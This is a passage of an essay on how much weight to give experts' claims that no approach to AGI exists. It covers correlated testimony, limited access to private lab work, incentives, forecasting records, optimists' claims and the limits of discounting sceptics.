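Five independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, have a combined ratio of 0.33, which would lower the forecast from 50 percent to about 25. But AI experts read the same papers and test the same models, so their statements aren't independent. If they all report the same gap in the field's knowledge, the listener has learned of only one gap and should lower the forecast by less.

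In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) explains when a second opinion adds evidence. If one expert has already said that no approach exists, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose blind followers would repeat the guru's view whether it was right or wrong. A follower who repeats it only 40 percent of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether or not the guru is right.

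Most experts fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence on one another. In the two-stage model's example, one fallible expert lowers the chance that an approach exists from 30 percent to 21. A second, fully independent expert would lower it to 15. But if the first has overlooked an existing approach, a colleague who reads the same journals has probably overlooked it too, perhaps nine times in ten. The second statement would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, and the chance would fall only from 21 percent to 20.

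In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general. It could fail, for example, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If a careful engineer compares LeCun with his critics and sides with LeCun, that choice is some evidence that LeCun is reliable, even if the engineer has no separate evidence about AGI.

For numerical estimates, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed how quickly extra sources lose their value. If the errors of J experts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the experts are worth as much as

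J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Raising 0.8 to the power of that number gives a rough combined ratio for five experts:

| Correlation between experts' errors | Equivalent number of independent experts | A 50% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 39% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 44% |

Adding more experts soon stops helping, because if the correlation between experts is ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts. At a correlation of 0.39, a survey of 475 researchers is equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

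Which row applies to AI is a matter of judgement. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu) cites correlations between experts' forecasts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Accurate forecasters agree partly because they are all close to the truth, so the correlation between their errors may be lower. The 0.39 comes from *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), which compared forecasts with the true values for 698 experts on 40 panels. None of these figures comes from people judging whether an approach to AGI exists. People judging that question mostly share the same published evidence, which is a reason to choose a high correlation.

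A listener can judge how much the experts depend on one another by asking how each reached the conclusion. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds weight if that expert used separate evidence or seriously looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons. Five researchers who tried five different methods and failed are more independent than five who read the same critique of LLMs. Testimony from five people at five rival laboratories is even better evidence of whether an approach exists, because each would know about work hidden from the others.

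In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, the correlation between experts depends above all on how closely their pieces of information are related, which supports looking at the evidence first. Random error makes experts disagree more, so disagreement doesn't prove that they have independent insights.

Agreement doesn't prove that experts are right, either. Cooke checked whether the true values fell inside experts' 90 percent ranges. On panels that were accurate overall, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be more accurate, but on inaccurate panels they tended to be less accurate. A listener therefore learns little from a consensus without knowing which kind of panel produced it. Cooke advises looking for "better experts not bigger crowds". Choosing the most statistically accurate expert on each panel cut the average percentage error by a factor of more than 3,000.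 That figure exaggerates the benefit, because a few enormous misses dominate the average and he chose the experts by their results on the same questions.

### What makes a witness worth more

An expert's access to the leading work matters most when the claim is that no approach exists. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. The descriptions seem trustworthy until the listener looks up and sees that the man is blindfolded. Many AI experts can see only part of the leading work, because the laboratories keep their strongest models private. Alpöge had a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis for four days before he announced it. During that time, an excellent number theorist could have sincerely said that nobody knew how to prove it.

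A record of scored forecasts is the best evidence of judgement, and Goldman thinks it may be the best guide a layperson has. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which hardly anyone today can predict but anyone there on the day can check by looking up. A layperson can likewise check an expert's old predictions about AI once they come due. Nobody has a record on the arrival of AGI, so short-term forecasts have to serve as a substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use its panel's forecasts of programming scores to identify the most accurate people and see what they believe about other topics. A quarter of its superforecasters expected at least 60 percent on the hard problems by 2030, while the median expert expected 33 percent. Skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting economic change.

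In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky proposes a quicker test: asking the expert what they are sure nobody can do within two years. He reasons that anyone able to rule things out for ten years should readily make the weaker claim about two. He admits that the panellists he asked had a special reason for caution, because Demis Hassabis was in the room and might have had DeepMind do whatever they named.

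Yudkowsky's version of the test is a little unfair because it asks for the *least* impressive such achievement. An expert may not be able to say exactly where the limit is and still know that some things are far beyond it. A fairer version would ask for several specific tasks with a probability for each. An expert who refuses even that should get little more weight than someone with a feeling that the problem is hard.

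Incentives can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. LeCun has a financial reason to believe that LLMs won't suffice, because his company is built on an alternative, while the heads of companies that sell LLMs have a financial reason to believe the opposite. A commentary in Project Syndicate describes sceptics' worry that the media reward experts for catering to popular prejudices, which could make the best-known experts less accurate than obscure ones.

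An expert's sense of difficulty also goes out of date when the tools change. In 2017, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one had to go before a single computer science student from 2017 could do in a week anything that neural network researchers of the earlier time could do at all. The most common answer was five years. This is only an impression, since he didn't know the respondents' credentials, but it shows why "this is exhausting work" is poor evidence about the next decade. METR's estimate that research at Anthropic has sped up is a reason to discount such complaints further now. They would deserve more weight in a field whose tools have hardly changed for decades.

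### People who say they know how

The same tests apply to optimists. Suppose 80 percent of people with a workable approach would say they had one, as would 20 percent of people without one. In the two-stage model with a two-year lead time, hearing such a claim raises the ten-year forecast from 53 percent to 75 percent. But if investors reward such claims and 60 percent of people without a workable approach make them, the forecast rises only to 57 percent.

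The history of AI suggests caution, since Simon and Minsky had working programs and their predictions were still wrong by decades. Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* warns that when an LLM does something impressive, people rightly conclude that it is more capable than they thought, but often forget to conclude that the task also needed less general intelligence than they thought.

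Optimists' views can also depend on one another. Benson-Tilsen noticed that the people he talked to gave a wide variety of reasons for expecting AGI soon. This might be because many independent arguments support that conclusion, because people accepted it for some other reason and found arguments afterwards, or because he had talked to an unrepresentative group, which he says he had. He worries that many of them are deferring to others. A listener should therefore combine the testimony of five enthusiasts from the same circle in the same way as that of five sceptics.

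Yudkowsky made one of the more specific optimistic claims about AI's abilities, though he finds the prospect alarming. Mowshowitz quotes his view that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He argues that this proof, unlike earlier ones, can't be explained by AI solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

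If he is right, "no one knows how" is already false for a large class of tasks, and the dispute is about how much of the economy consists of tasks with definite tests. His claim is specific, since the next few years will show whether these methods work on other testable problems. His access is weaker, because he doesn't work at a leading laboratory.

### Whether discounting proves too much

Treating experts' ignorance as such weak evidence would be a bad rule, because it would protect every speculative technology from expert criticism. Nobody knows how to build antigravity devices or time machines either, and a believer in them could answer every physicist with the story of Wilbur Wright.

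Discounting the testimony can return a forecaster's estimate to the prior but can't raise it any higher. Someone who gives an antigravity machine a 0.1 percent chance within ten years, and then ignores physicists who say that nobody knows how to build one, still gives it 0.1 percent. If they instead gave the testimony a likelihood ratio of 0.8, their estimate would fall to 0.08 percent. Physicists can also explain which well-tested laws most such machines would break. That explanation is much stronger evidence than a statement of ignorance, and the discount doesn't apply to it.

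By the same arithmetic, discounting sceptics can raise a forecast for AGI only slightly. Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability gives a 2.6 percent chance of AGI within ten years if one knows nothing about current systems. Ignoring every sceptic leaves that figure unchanged, and giving one sceptic a likelihood ratio of 0.8 lowers it to 2.1 percent. To get from 2.6 to 50 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 37, and none of that evidence can come from the mistakes of past experts.

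This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Priors are partly subjective, so an enthusiast can start at 50 percent for no good reason and then dismiss everyone who disagrees. Writing down the prior and its reference class before listening to any experts makes that harder. The discount is also limited to what people say about their own ignorance. If a laboratory announces that a new training method will give its models lasting memory, and two years later the models still can't retain last week's work, that failure is an experimental result and should count in full.
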